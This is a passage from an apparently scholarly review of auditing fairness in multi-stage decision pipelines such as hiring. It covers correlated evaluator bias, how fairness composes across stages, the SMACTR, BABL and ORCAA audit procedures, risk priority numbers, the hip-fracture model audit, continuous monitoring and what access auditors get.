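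*variance of the averaged bias = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k]*

Adding evaluators shrinks the second term in the bracket but does not change *ρ*. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve evaluators reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel is almost as biased as one person. It is far more consistent, however, because averaging reduces the noise to 29% of one person's.

Auditors can mistake consistency between evaluators for quality. When two evaluators score the same candidate, any bias they share cancels out of the difference between their scores. Sharing a bias therefore makes two panels agree more often. To detect a shared bias, an auditor needs cases with known answers, such as applications whose merits someone has established independently.

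Arbuzov used the model to compare three interviewers who average their scores as a panel with three who act as successive hurdles, each with a veto. He simulated 2,500 employers and measured how much one group's share of hires varied between employers. The variation was about a third of the group's share of applicants when the interviewers' biases were independent, and about half when the biases were identical. These figures were nearly the same for panels and hurdles. Panels chose slightly better hires, with success rates 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher, but needed three interviews per applicant, compared with about 1.45 for hurdles. In the model, choosing interviewers with different biases does more to make treatment consistent than changing how their scores are combined.

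He also simulated having one executive make the final decision after two panels of eight. When biases within panels were independent, the group's share of hires varied between firms by 13.9 percentage points with an executive and 8.4 with a third panel. When panel members' biases had a correlation of 0.8, the share varied slightly less with the executive (15.0 points against 17.5), but only because one person's scores are noisier. The executive's hires succeeded 83.9% of the time and the panel's 85.9%.

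Another simulation concerns a bias that every stage shares. Two equally large and equally able groups pass through six gates, and each gate advances half of the remaining candidates. Every gate gives one group the same small advantage. Arbuzov reports how many favoured candidates survive for each disfavoured one, and the impact ratios follow from those figures:

| Gate | Favoured survivors per disfavoured survivor | Stage ratio | Cumulative ratio |
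|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The gap in pass rates falls from 6.8 percentage points at the first gate to 1.6 at the sixth, although the bias never changes. The disfavoured candidates who pass the early gates are better on average than the favoured candidates who do, which offsets some of the bias at later gates. An auditor who examined only the last gate would find almost no disparity, even though the favoured group's share of the remaining candidates had risen from 50% to 61%.

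The model is largely untested. Nobody has estimated its bias parameters from a real panel, and its evaluators never talk to each other or learn. Arbuzov compared it with measurements from one setting, a machine-learning conference that on two occasions sent the same papers to two separate committees. In 2014, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted, and the model gave 48.1%. However, that calculation used the measured correlation between the committees' scores as an input and had no separate term for bias. The match supports the arithmetic of averaging and cut-offs but doesn't test the claims about shared bias, which still rest on theory.

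*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) reports that adding a "blind" software inspector to a pipeline of language-model agents left accuracy unchanged with two models and lowered it with two others.

### When stages judge different qualities

The product rule covers everyone who applies, but an auditor may care more about whether capable applicants have the same chance in each group. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows when the product rule also applies to this kind of fairness.

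They call a decision "(1 + ε)-equal opportunity" if qualified people from the minority are at least 1 + ε times as likely to succeed as qualified people from the majority. With ε at zero, the minority does at least as well. A positive ε allows an organisation to compensate for a known bias. Their proof concerns a company that interviews some applicants and hires some of those it interviews, and it makes three assumptions:

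- among people qualified for the job, minority applicants are at least 1 + ε times as likely to get an interview;
- among qualified people who get an interview, minority applicants are at least 1 + δ times as likely to get the job;
- the company hires nobody without an interview.

The third assumption means that a qualified person's chance of a job equals the chance of an interview multiplied by the chance of a job after an interview. Each factor is larger for the minority by at least the stated amount, so:

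*minority's chance of a job ≥ (1 + ε) × (1 + δ) × majority's chance of a job*

Bower and colleagues illustrate this with 100 applicants, 90 from the majority and 10 from the minority, with the same proportion qualified in each group. The company interviews 20 people and hires two, choosing only qualified people. The table gives expected numbers, so some entries are fractions.

| Minority's relative chance at interview stage | Minority's relative chance at hiring stage | Interviewed (majority / minority) | Hired (majority / minority) |
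|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15 / 5 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 / 2 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| 3 | ⅓ | 15 / 5 | 1.8 / 0.2 |
| ⅓ | 3 | 19.3 / 0.7 | 1.8 / 0.2 |

A threefold preference produces the same expected number of hires at either stage. When the disparities at the two stages cancel out, the company hires 2% of each group on average, whether it expects to interview five minority applicants or fewer than one. But a company that expects to interview 0.7 minority applicants will often interview none, and then it has none to favour at the hiring stage. Bower and colleagues conclude that getting the first stage right is important.

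The first assumption is the weak one. It requires the interview stage to treat people fairly according to whether they are qualified for the job, but whoever reads the CVs may judge only the quality of the CV. Someone may have every skill the job needs but a poor CV because nobody showed them how to write one.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women are capable of doing a job, and 180 of the men but only 120 of the women have good CVs. The recruiter invites 80% of the people with good CVs, regardless of sex, and nobody else, so 144 of the capable men and 96 of the capable women get interviews. The interviewers then hire half of the capable people they meet, also regardless of sex, for a total of 72 men and 48 women. Each stage is fair by its own standard, but a capable woman is two-thirds as likely to be hired as a capable man.

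Emelianov and colleagues could prove that fair stages make a fair pipeline because they used one definition of a suitable candidate throughout. An auditor should therefore ask what each stage measures before combining the results. Outside hiring, *From Models to Systems* (2024) describes recommendation systems in which the stage that retrieves candidate items may be optimised for a different goal from the stage that makes the final choice.

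Splitting cases between a model and a person can cause similar problems. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example in which a fair classifier and a fair human expert become unfair when a rule sends some cases to the expert. A classifier that is fair when it decides every case may be unfair on the subset it still decides. A vendor's test on all applicants therefore would not establish that the model is fair if the deployer uses it only for clear-cut cases.

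### Fair components in an unfair system

The arguments so far compare groups. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mostly uses a stricter standard, individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances. Any two people are assigned a number for how different they are, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different, and the difference between their chances must not exceed that number. Dwork and Ilvento found several ways in which components that meet this standard can form a system that doesn't.

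Competition between advertisers can create a disparity even when each advertiser follows a defensible rule. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them its advertisement half the time. A seller of household goods bids for the first person 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time, because the second buys more, and it always outbids the employer. The first person sees the job advertisement 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5) and the second 20% (0.4 × 0.5). An audit of the employer's bids alone would find equal treatment.

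Applying to several places can widen the gap between two applicants' chances. If one student has a 50% chance at each of two colleges and another has a 1% chance at each, their chances of at least one offer are 75% and about 2%. The gap grows from 49 percentage points at each college to about 73 overall.

When an outcome requires several approvals, people can have unequal chances of reaching it even if each stage treats them equally. Suppose a university admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay for themselves, five need help with a quarter of the tuition, and three need all of it. The financial aid office cannot fund everyone, so it offers each student a full package with the same probability. The two who can pay will attend either way, but the other eight will attend only if they are offered aid, so students with the same academic record have different chances of attending.

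Correcting a disparity between two groups can leave a subgroup at a disadvantage. Suppose the seller of household goods bids most heavily for new mothers, and the employer raises its bids for all women after noticing that too few of them see its job advertisement. The employer now reaches more women without children, but the seller still outbids it for new mothers. Men and women see the job advertisement at equal rates overall, although new mothers still rarely see it. The employer may have no data on who is a parent, and collecting it may be illegal in some places.

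Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing individual components without understanding the whole system cannot establish whether the system is fair or unfair. Components that look unfair alone can sometimes combine into a fair system. Their proofs show that such outcomes are possible but don't establish how often they occur, although Dwork and Ilvento cite field studies of online advertising that observed the effects of competition.

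### How the composition of a pool matters

*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies pipelines in which a person's result depends on who else passed the earlier stage. In its example, a company first selects a team, or "cohort", and later scores its members.

Two stages that are each fair to the people they compare can still form a pipeline that treats equally qualified people differently. For example, a company might choose among 100 equally qualified people in ten fixed teams of ten by picking one team at random and hiring everyone on it. Later, it would promote all of the new employees if they came from team 7 and none of them otherwise. Hiring is fair because everyone has a 10% chance. Promotion is fair among the people it compares because teammates always get the same result. Yet once hired, a member of team 7 is certain of promotion and an equally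 qualified member of team 3 has no chance, which is the largest difference possible.

Nobody would adopt that promotion rule openly, so Dwork and colleagues also compare two teams of five under more realistic policies. One promotes a single person, with better-qualified people more likely to be chosen, and the other gives every member a bonus that depends on the team's average.

| Person | Qualification (0–1) | Team average | Chance of promotion | Equal team bonus |
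|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 35% | 60 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 0.6 | 25% | 60 |
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 57% | 40 |
| George | 0.6 | 0.4 | 36% | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Alice has stronger colleagues and is much less likely to be promoted. George is less qualified than Bob but more likely to be promoted. The advantage reverses under the team bonus.

An employer can create such differences with good intentions. If it places talented minority recruits together for mutual support and spreads talented majority recruits among the other teams, the minority recruits compete with one another for promotions. If it instead separates the minority recruits so that each stands out on a weaker team, they are at a disadvantage for the team bonus. A malicious employer could pair each minority recruit with a slightly better majority colleague. Team averages would look normal, but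 minority recruits would almost never be the best on their team.

Separate audits of hiring and promotion would miss this, because the hiring auditor would find equal chances of selection and the promotion auditor would find that the best-qualified member of each team had the best chance. The evidence is in the records of who was grouped with whom. The same problem arises in the hiring pipeline if recruiters give several interviewers their own shortlists and each interviewer picks the best person on their list. It disappears if the interviewers score each candidate against a fixed standard, regardless of who else is on the shortlist.

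### Why testing only the whole is not enough

Dwork and colleagues accept that treating the pipeline as a single unit and comparing similar people's final outcomes would catch the unfairness in the team examples, but they give three reasons not to rely on this approach.

Testing a whole system does not show how to design any particular component, which is why the employer had difficulty using the figure of 0.68.

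Comparing people's chances only from the start of the pipeline can miss unfairness that they experience partway through. Suppose Alice and Bob are similar candidates, and the similarity measure allows their chances to differ by up to 10 percentage points. Each has a 10% chance of being hired. If hired, Alice would have a 90% chance of promotion and Bob a 10% chance. At the start of the pipeline, their chances of promotion are therefore 9% and 1%, and the 8-point difference is within the limit. Once they are both hired, the difference is 80 points. The appropriate comparison depends on the setting. When interviews directly follow CV screening, only the final result may matter, but a promotion decision made years after hiring should be tested separately.

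Averages can also hide differences in certainty. One recruit may receive an offer with a 70% chance of promotion, while an equally qualified recruit has a 70% chance of an offer that guarantees promotion and a 30% chance of one that rules it out. Both have the same overall chance of promotion, but only the second recruit can plan ahead, because the offer settles whether they will be promoted.

The third, practical reason is that a test of the whole system covers one combination of stages, and any later change invalidates it. Companies revise their pay policies as the market changes, and the manager who sets bonuses may not know that software screened the applicants.

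Dwork and colleagues therefore propose making the early stage "robust", meaning that it stays fair in combination with any later rule from a declared family. The simplest family contains rules that score each person independently of the rest of the cohort, and any individually fair selection works with those rules. A broader family contains rules that can take the cohort into account, provided that replacing one member with a similar person changes little. For that family, the company must choose cohorts so that similar people have similar chances of being selected alongside similar groups of people. Dwork and colleagues give selection procedures that achieve this.

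The proofs cover two stages that share one measure of similarity, and Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that obtaining such a measure is the main practical obstacle to individual fairness. Even without that measure, dividing the audit by stage is useful. One auditor can check how the early stage forms its pools, and another can check that each new version of the later rule stays within the declared family, so a change in pay policy does not require a new audit of the whole pipeline.

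## The steps of an audit, from scope to follow-up

Two auditors can divide a pipeline between them only if somebody has first written down what each part covers and what counts as a failure. Much of an audit consists of such preparation. Published procedures group the work differently, but a complete audit has about ten steps:

| Step | Who does it | Document it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Whoever commissions the audit, with the auditor | Terms of engagement |
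| System boundary | Auditor, with the vendor's and deployer's staff | Map of the system, with version and settings |
| Stakeholders and harms | Auditor, with people the system affects | Ethical matrix or impact assessment |
| Criteria | Legislator, standards body, or auditor and client | List of conditions the system must meet |
| Evidence plan | Auditor | Checklist of documents, interviews and tests |
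| Testing | Auditor, or the organisation's own staff with the auditor checking | Test records |
| Findings | Auditor | Ranked list of failures |
| Report | Auditor | Scope, results and opinion |
| Remedy | Vendor and deployer | Plan with actions, owners and dates |
| Re-audit | Deployer, vendor and auditor | Monitoring log and list of triggers |

### Three procedures compared

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes an audit that a company's own employees carry out before a product launches. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). The artifacts are documents and other records produced during development.

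| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and likely effects | Product team: product requirements, statement of ethical principles. Auditors: ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interview staff and trace who built what | Stakeholder map, system map, interview transcripts, first draft of a failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Check that the necessary records exist | Product team: model cards (a model's intended uses and performance), datasheets (a dataset's origin and contents). Auditors: checklist |
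| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles | Both teams: remediation plan. Auditors: summary report, based on a file of the design's history |

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by staff of the auditing company BABL AI, models algorithm audits on financial audits, in which a company prepares its accounts and an outsider checks them. In their "criterion audit", the organisation tests its own system and submits the results. The external auditor first learns how the system works, then reviews the documents, verifies that they are true, publishes a report and certifies the outcome. BABL's staff argue that auditors who ran the tests themselves would lack the independence to judge the results, but concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

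The procedure in *Pragmatic auditing* suits both internal and external auditors. It follows the planning, fieldwork and reporting phases that auditors of ordinary information systems use. During planning, the auditor compares the system with a standard diagram of a machine-learning project, from formulating the problem to deploying the system, and selects the steps to examine. A European Commission checklist provides questions about the risks at each step.

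The procedures differ most in where their criteria come from. SMACTR auditors use the company's declared principles, and criterion auditors use a law or published standard. *Pragmatic auditing* relies heavily on the developers' own specifications and acknowledges that this can create blind spots.

### Mandate and boundary

The mandate specifies who wants the audit, what authority the auditor has and who will read the result. Raji and colleagues do not cover how a company should choose systems to audit. *Pragmatic auditing* recommends checking whether an audit is feasible before planning it, since some system owners restrict access to code and data and others never kept the necessary records.

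The next step is to decide what the audit will cover. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, O'Neil (2023), a mathematician who founded the auditing company ORCAA, recommends defining a "use case" that specifies where, when and how people use a system, on whom, and for which decisions.

In the hiring pipeline, the audit's results depend on where the auditor draws the boundary. The model alone rejects nobody, so it has no selection rate, but an auditor could compare how many men and women score above the median of all applicants. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 men and 480 of the 1,000 women score above it.

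| Boundary | What the auditor compares | Men | Women | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Scores above the median | 52% | 48% | 0.92 | Met |
| Tool with the cut-off at 60 | Passes at the cut-off | 50% | 42% | 0.84 | Met |
| Tool with the cut-off at 75 | Passes at the cut-off | 20% | 14% | 0.70 | Not met |
| Whole process, cut-off at 60 | Job offers | 5% | 3.4% | 0.68 | Not met |

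All four figures are correct, so the vendor could truthfully advertise 0.92, and an employer might mistake that for a finding about its own hiring. The boundary document should therefore state the version and settings audited and the stages left out. *Pragmatic auditing* suggests marking the examined steps on the project diagram to show the "audit coverage", just as programmers report what share of their code their tests run.

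### Whether the objective is open to question

An audit's boundary can also exclude the decision to build the system. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy, a risk they call "bias laundering". Officials turn a political choice into a technical target, auditors check the system against compliance metrics, and the choice reaches the public with the authority of an audit. For example, a welfare agency's fraud model might have the same error rate for every group while serving a policy that is too harsh on all of them.

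One reply is that auditors can question the objective during scoping. SMACTR places the ethical review before any testing, and Raji and colleagues want auditors to be able to conclude that a product should be abandoned. They illustrate this with an invented consultancy and two of its clients. The first client wants photo booths that take a picture when someone smiles. The auditors find that the detector could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. They suggest using more varied training data and leaving the feature off until a customer turns it on. The second client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Raji and colleagues conclude that the consultancy might have to delay or cancel that project.

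For hiring tools, *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) presents a matrix that helps auditors uncover the assumptions used to justify a system. In the hiring pipeline, one such assumption is that past interview invitations show who can do the job.

An auditor can question a system's objective only with explicit authority to recommend against using the system at all. Internal auditors may hesitate to reject their company's business plan, and the company wrote the principles they apply. A criterion auditor can conclude that a tool meets the law but has no criterion for whether the tool should exist. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also give affected communities influence over objectives before deployment. They would add questions about the objective to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, without creating a new regulator.

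### Stakeholders and harms

ORCAA looks for possible harms with an "ethical matrix", based on a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham and described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. Each group with an interest in the system gets a row, and a subgroup with distinct concerns gets its own. The auditors describe the system to representatives of each group in plain language and ask how it could fail or benefit them. The answers become the columns. The auditors then estimate how likely each harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. They colour a cell red for grave harm or a breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow for a lesser worry and green where the system serves the group's interests.

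The article's simplest example is a payments company whose software blocks suspicious transactions and freezes the customers' accounts. False alarms are a serious problem for customers and a moderate one for the company. Missed fraud harms the company but doesn't matter to honest customers. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

A matrix for the hiring pipeline might look like this:

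| Stakeholder | Tool rejects capable people | Employer hires unsuitable people | Staff spend less time per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with career gaps | Red | – | Yellow |
| Other applicants | Yellow | – | Yellow |
| Recruiters | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Employer | Yellow | Yellow | Green |

Applicants with career gaps have their own row because past recruiters may have invited few of them, and the model learned from their decisions. The auditors might not have thought to list this group separately if they had consulted only the employer.

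*Auditing Algorithmic Risk* also applies the matrix to Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave some users dieting advice. Visitors with eating disorders have their own row, where the cell for harmful advice is red. The article argues that such an audit could have prevented the failure. But ORCAA drew up this matrix after the failure and imagined the stakeholders' answers, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

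### Ranking the failures

Auditors rarely have time to test for every failure. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering, helps auditors decide which to test for first. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and records the causes and effects of each failure. Aerospace companies and medical device makers have long used FMEA, but in 2020 Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for ethical risks in large commercial AI systems.

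Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted SMACTR for hospitals and rank failures by a "risk priority number":

*risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection*

Here are two possible failures in the hiring pipeline, with each factor scored from 1 to 5:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
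| The model gives low scores to capable people with career gaps | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 | 1 |
| A software update reverses the scores, so the cut-off rejects the best applicants | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

Reversed scores would ruin a whole recruitment round, but a recruiter would soon notice the poor CVs. Undervaluing applicants with career gaps does less damage in any one round, but it could continue for years because nobody reads the rejected CVs. To make it easier to detect, a recruiter could regularly read a random sample of CVs from below the cut-off, which might reduce the score for difficulty of detection from 5 to 2 and the product from 60 to 24.

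Multiplying the scores is hard to justify because they are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could just as well have labelled its five levels of severity 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The order would be the same, but the career-gap failure would score 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 and the reversed-scores failure 100 × 2 × 2 = 400, which swaps their ranks.

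Different failures can also get the same product. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* scores failures in a clinical workflow. A doctor's own error in interpreting the data gets 3 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 4 for detection. A misinterpretation caused by faulty AI output gets 6, 10 and 2. Both products are 120, although the second failure is more frequent and easier to catch.

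Liu and colleagues warn that the number does not measure safety and that auditors should not use it to set a threshold for acceptable risk. They use it only to rank risks and to provide a baseline for later audits. Auditors can reduce the problem by reporting the separate scores beside the product. They can also list in advance the outcomes that must never happen, as hospitals do for operations on the wrong limb, and test for those outcomes regardless of rank.

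### Criteria and evidence

BABL's staff require each criterion to be specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. They wrote 14 criteria for the bias audits that New York City requires of hiring tools. Eight cover how impact ratios are calculated, three cover governance, and three cover the organisation's own risk assessment. Under one governance criterion, the organisation must show that whoever is accountable for bias has real influence over changes to the product.

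The governance and risk criteria go beyond the law, which requires only the calculation. BABL's staff included them because the calculation depends on earlier judgements. Suppose a risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. An impact ratio based on everyone the tool "recommended" would then miss much of the disparity. The auditor who finds this should tell the auditor checking the ratios, who can ask whether the organisation counted the right outcome.

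Some criteria require a decision about which differences between groups are justified. Colorado's insurance regulator, with ORCAA's help, drafted tests of whether life insurers treat applicants of different races alike. The draft allows insurers to account for the type of policy, the size of the death benefit, and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. An insurer must investigate further if the remaining gap in approval rates is statistically significant and larger than 5 percentage points. The choice of factors can decide the result. US mortgage lenders rely on credit scores that long counted mortgage payments but ignored rent, which favoured homeowners. ORCAA's staff think statisticians cannot settle whether such a factor is legitimate, because that is a question of ethics and policy.

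The evidence plan lists what the auditor needs to see for each criterion. *Pragmatic auditing* distinguishes information that developers disclose, such as a model card, from experiments that an auditor runs with whatever access the organisation grants. An experiment can show whether the disclosed information is true. Criterion auditors also verify claims by inspecting communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. If documents are missing, an internal auditor may be able to make the product team write them, but an outside auditor cannot. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the social network's partly published code, therefore lists the points where it could go no further, whereas a SMACTR audit would have collected documents.

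The pilot audits in *Pragmatic auditing* show that an audit can come too late or too early to get all the evidence it needs. The first concerned software that recommends settings for a safety component to engineers, who choose one and apply it by hand. The product was nearly ready for sale, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. The second concerned GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises and stops if its cameras detect an expression of pain. It was still a research project, and its developers had not yet produced enough records of its data and models to audit.

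Both pilots were still useful. In the first, the auditors found that the interface did not show how uncertain the recommendations were and that nobody logged which one the engineers chose. They proposed logging these choices and occasionally shuffling the recommendations to see whether engineers were just taking the top one. In the second, they specified which records the developers should start keeping and asked for proof that the filming complied with data protection law. But the auditors mainly examined documents, roles and responsibilities. They did not measure how often either system made mistakes, so the pilots are better evidence that the procedure is workable than that it finds faults.

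### Testing and findings

Testing usually begins with the organisation's own claims. *Pragmatic auditing* suggests that developers write out their argument for why the system is good enough, so that auditors can challenge its assumptions. Auditors should also design their own tests where the developers' are inadequate, even though this makes audits harder to compare.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested SMACTR more concretely in a hospital study, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. They used a modified version of the procedure to audit a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays. Some of them had helped develop the model, so this was a first-party audit.

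The model did extremely well on the conventional measure, the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture gets a higher score than one without. It achieved 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On X-rays from a hospital in another country it achieved 0.980. However, the cut-off chosen at the first hospital gave a substantially different balance of missed fractures and false alarms at the second. The model still ranked patients well, but a hospital that adopted it with the original cut-off would not have got the performance it expected.

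A radiologist then looked at every error in a set of 400 X-rays and noticed that many involved abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. The auditors labelled all the hips with abnormal bones or joints, including those the model had classified correctly. Liu and colleagues report an error rate of 50% for these hips and 2.5% overall. The 50% is based on very few cases, since 2.5% of 400 X-rays is only about ten errors. Liu and colleagues recommend confirming such subgroup findings in a larger sample. Still, neither the comparison with radiologists nor the test at a second hospital had revealed the pattern.

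*The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) describes a plan for a similar audit of a skin-cancer triage tool already in use at hospitals in Birmingham, England. The researchers also planned to interview the participants to find out whether the procedure helps staff detect and report safety problems.

### The report

A criterion auditor's public report must state whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. BABL's staff also recommend stating what was out of scope and how much assurance the audit provides. The audited organisation may check a draft for factual errors and material omissions. A SMACTR report is mainly for the company's own leaders and product teams. It summarises a "design history file", a record borrowed from the medical device industry that lets later readers reconstruct the key decisions.

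BABL has used its framework in New York since 2022, and its staff describe several problems. Financial auditors choose from four types of opinion with fixed meanings, one of which is a formal refusal to give an opinion. Algorithm auditors have no widely accepted equivalent, so readers cannot be sure what a "pass" means. The city's law requires an employer to have had an audit within the past year and to publish a summary, but it does not require the tool to pass. Companies can also shop around for a lenient auditor, so an auditor who adopts strict independence rules risks losing business. BABL's staff acknowledge that they have a business interest in the spread of audits, which makes their criticisms of the market somewhat more credible.

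### Who has to act

A finding leads to a remedy only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Liu and colleagues separate the developer's options from the user's. The developer can retrain the model on more examples of the cases it gets wrong, move the recommended cut-off or narrow the intended use, although a regulator may have to approve major changes. The user usually cannot alter the model but can add human checks, restrict the tool to certain cases or stop using it.

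In the hiring pipeline, only the vendor can correct how the model scores career gaps. The employer can immediately lower the cut-off, which would let more applicants with career gaps through but give recruiters more CVs to read. It can also change how its interviewers work, which the vendor cannot. A remediation plan should therefore assign each action to a named person at the vendor or the employer. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that a public body's contract should let it change vendors or shut a system down without losing essential data or services. Otherwise, the body may be unable to act on a serious finding.

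Audit procedures differ on whether auditors should help plan the remediation. In SMACTR, auditors and engineers write the remediation plan together. ORCAA's staff hold that an auditor should locate and measure problems and leave the solutions to others. Joint planning uses what the auditors have learned, but in the next audit they would have to judge a solution they helped design.

Engineers will also want to know how close to equal the error rates must be before they can stop. Raji and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it. They suggest that the field develop thresholds like those for tolerable risk in safety engineering.

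Remedies can also do harm. One option for the hip-fracture model was to exclude patients with deformed bones from its intended use. Liu and colleagues caution that such exclusions can create a two-tier service if the excluded patients get worse care. Suddenly withdrawing a tool that staff depend on may also hurt patients, so Liu and colleagues recommend comparing that harm with the harm of continuing to use it.

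### Re-audit and monitoring

The auditor should state in the report what will trigger the next audit. *Pragmatic auditing* suggests either a fixed schedule or events such as deployment in a new social setting or a build-up of complaints. These should include complaints from people the system judges, since they often have no choice about its use. For the hiring pipeline, sensible triggers would include a new model version, a different cut-off, or use of the tool for another kind of job. The next auditor should begin by checking whether the organisation carried out the previous remedies.

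The main argument for continuous checks is that a system can change the day after an audit. If, one month after an annual audit, the employer raised its cut-off to 75, eleven months could pass before anyone measured the effect. O'Neil compares continuous checks to cockpit instruments, which pilots need in flight even though engineers tested the aircraft before it left the factory. The dials show the harms in the ethical matrix, and the red lines mark the limits that the organisation has agreed.

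Software could recalculate a fairness measure after every batch of decisions and record any result below a limit. *AuditMAI* (2024) proposes infrastructure that collects most of the evidence automatically, so that a new audit can start as soon as the last one ends. Liu and colleagues describe a stricter version, the "hard stop". The parties agree on a minimum level of performance in advance, to avoid arguing about it during a crisis. If the tool falls below that level, they take it out of use immediately.

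The pilots in *Pragmatic auditing* also suggested that late audits make compliance more expensive, because developers have trouble tracing a fault back to an early decision that nobody recorded. The paper considers having auditors work alongside developers throughout a project, but concludes that only high-risk systems would justify the expense.

Continuous checks are seriously limited because many measures need a correct answer to compare with the system's output. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals often do not collect one for every case, so monitors may have to rely on weaker signals such as user feedback and reports of adverse events. Employers likewise lack a correct answer for the applicants they reject.

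A monitor also covers only the harms that somebody thought to include. Nobody at the hospital would have set up an alert for abnormal bones before the radiologist reviewed the errors one by one. Periodic audits give people time to search in this open-ended way and to reconsider the boundary, the criteria and the objective. They can then add alerts for any new failures to the continuous system.

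## What auditors are allowed to see

The audited organisation usually decides what outside auditors may see, which limits the stages of a pipeline they can examine. Few get as much access as the auditors of the hip-fracture model, who had the X-rays, the model's answers and the correct diagnoses. This data allowed a radiologist to trace the model's errors to abnormal bones.

### Kinds of access

Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access. The auditor sees some of a model's inner workings, such as the probability behind a yes-or-no answer. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. In the hiring pipeline, each kind of access would support different findings:

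| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit invented CVs and compare their scores | Whether a different name or a career gap changes the score | Why the score changes |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values | How close the model came to a different answer | Most of the model's reasoning |
| White-box | Inspect and modify the model | Which signals drive the score, and which rare inputs cause failures | How the employer uses the score |
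| Outside-the-box | Read logs, training data and documents, and interview staff | Who passed each stage, and why the vendor chose past invitations as its target | How the model would score CVs unlike any it has received |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because only tests of the finished model are evidence about that particular model. The same training data can produce many models that behave differently, depending on how developers train them. Auditors can also reuse black-box tests when a vendor replaces its model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

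Such tests cannot reveal why developers made a choice. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the weighting.

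They also discuss giving auditors access to a system's "skeleton", which is its layout without the values the model has learned. This is particularly useful for pipelines. The layout might show that a hiring tool sorts applicants into job categories, scores the applicants in each category with a different algorithm and then applies a cut-off. Without the layout, an auditor could mistake these three stages for one.

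Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every possible input to a model, so they can miss rare failures. If they can query only the finished product, they also cannot separately test its parts, such as a filter on the model's outputs. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests are not always enough, which narrows the disagreement. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

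### Gathering evidence without cooperation

If a company refuses to cooperate, auditors can still study its public website using the methods that Sandvig and colleagues described, such as scraping pages and running test accounts. These methods can reveal an effect without locating its cause. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a study that ran test accounts on the social network X during the 2024 US presidential election and found a right-leaning bias in the default timelines of new accounts. From outside, researchers cannot tell whether such a bias comes from how X gathers posts, ranks them or treats paying users.

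Courts and welfare offices have no public feed to scrape, so auditors need other ways to get data. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) gives examples. ProPublica obtained its COMPAS data through a public records request, and the researchers Koulish and Evans used court orders to get data on a risk tool for US immigration enforcement.

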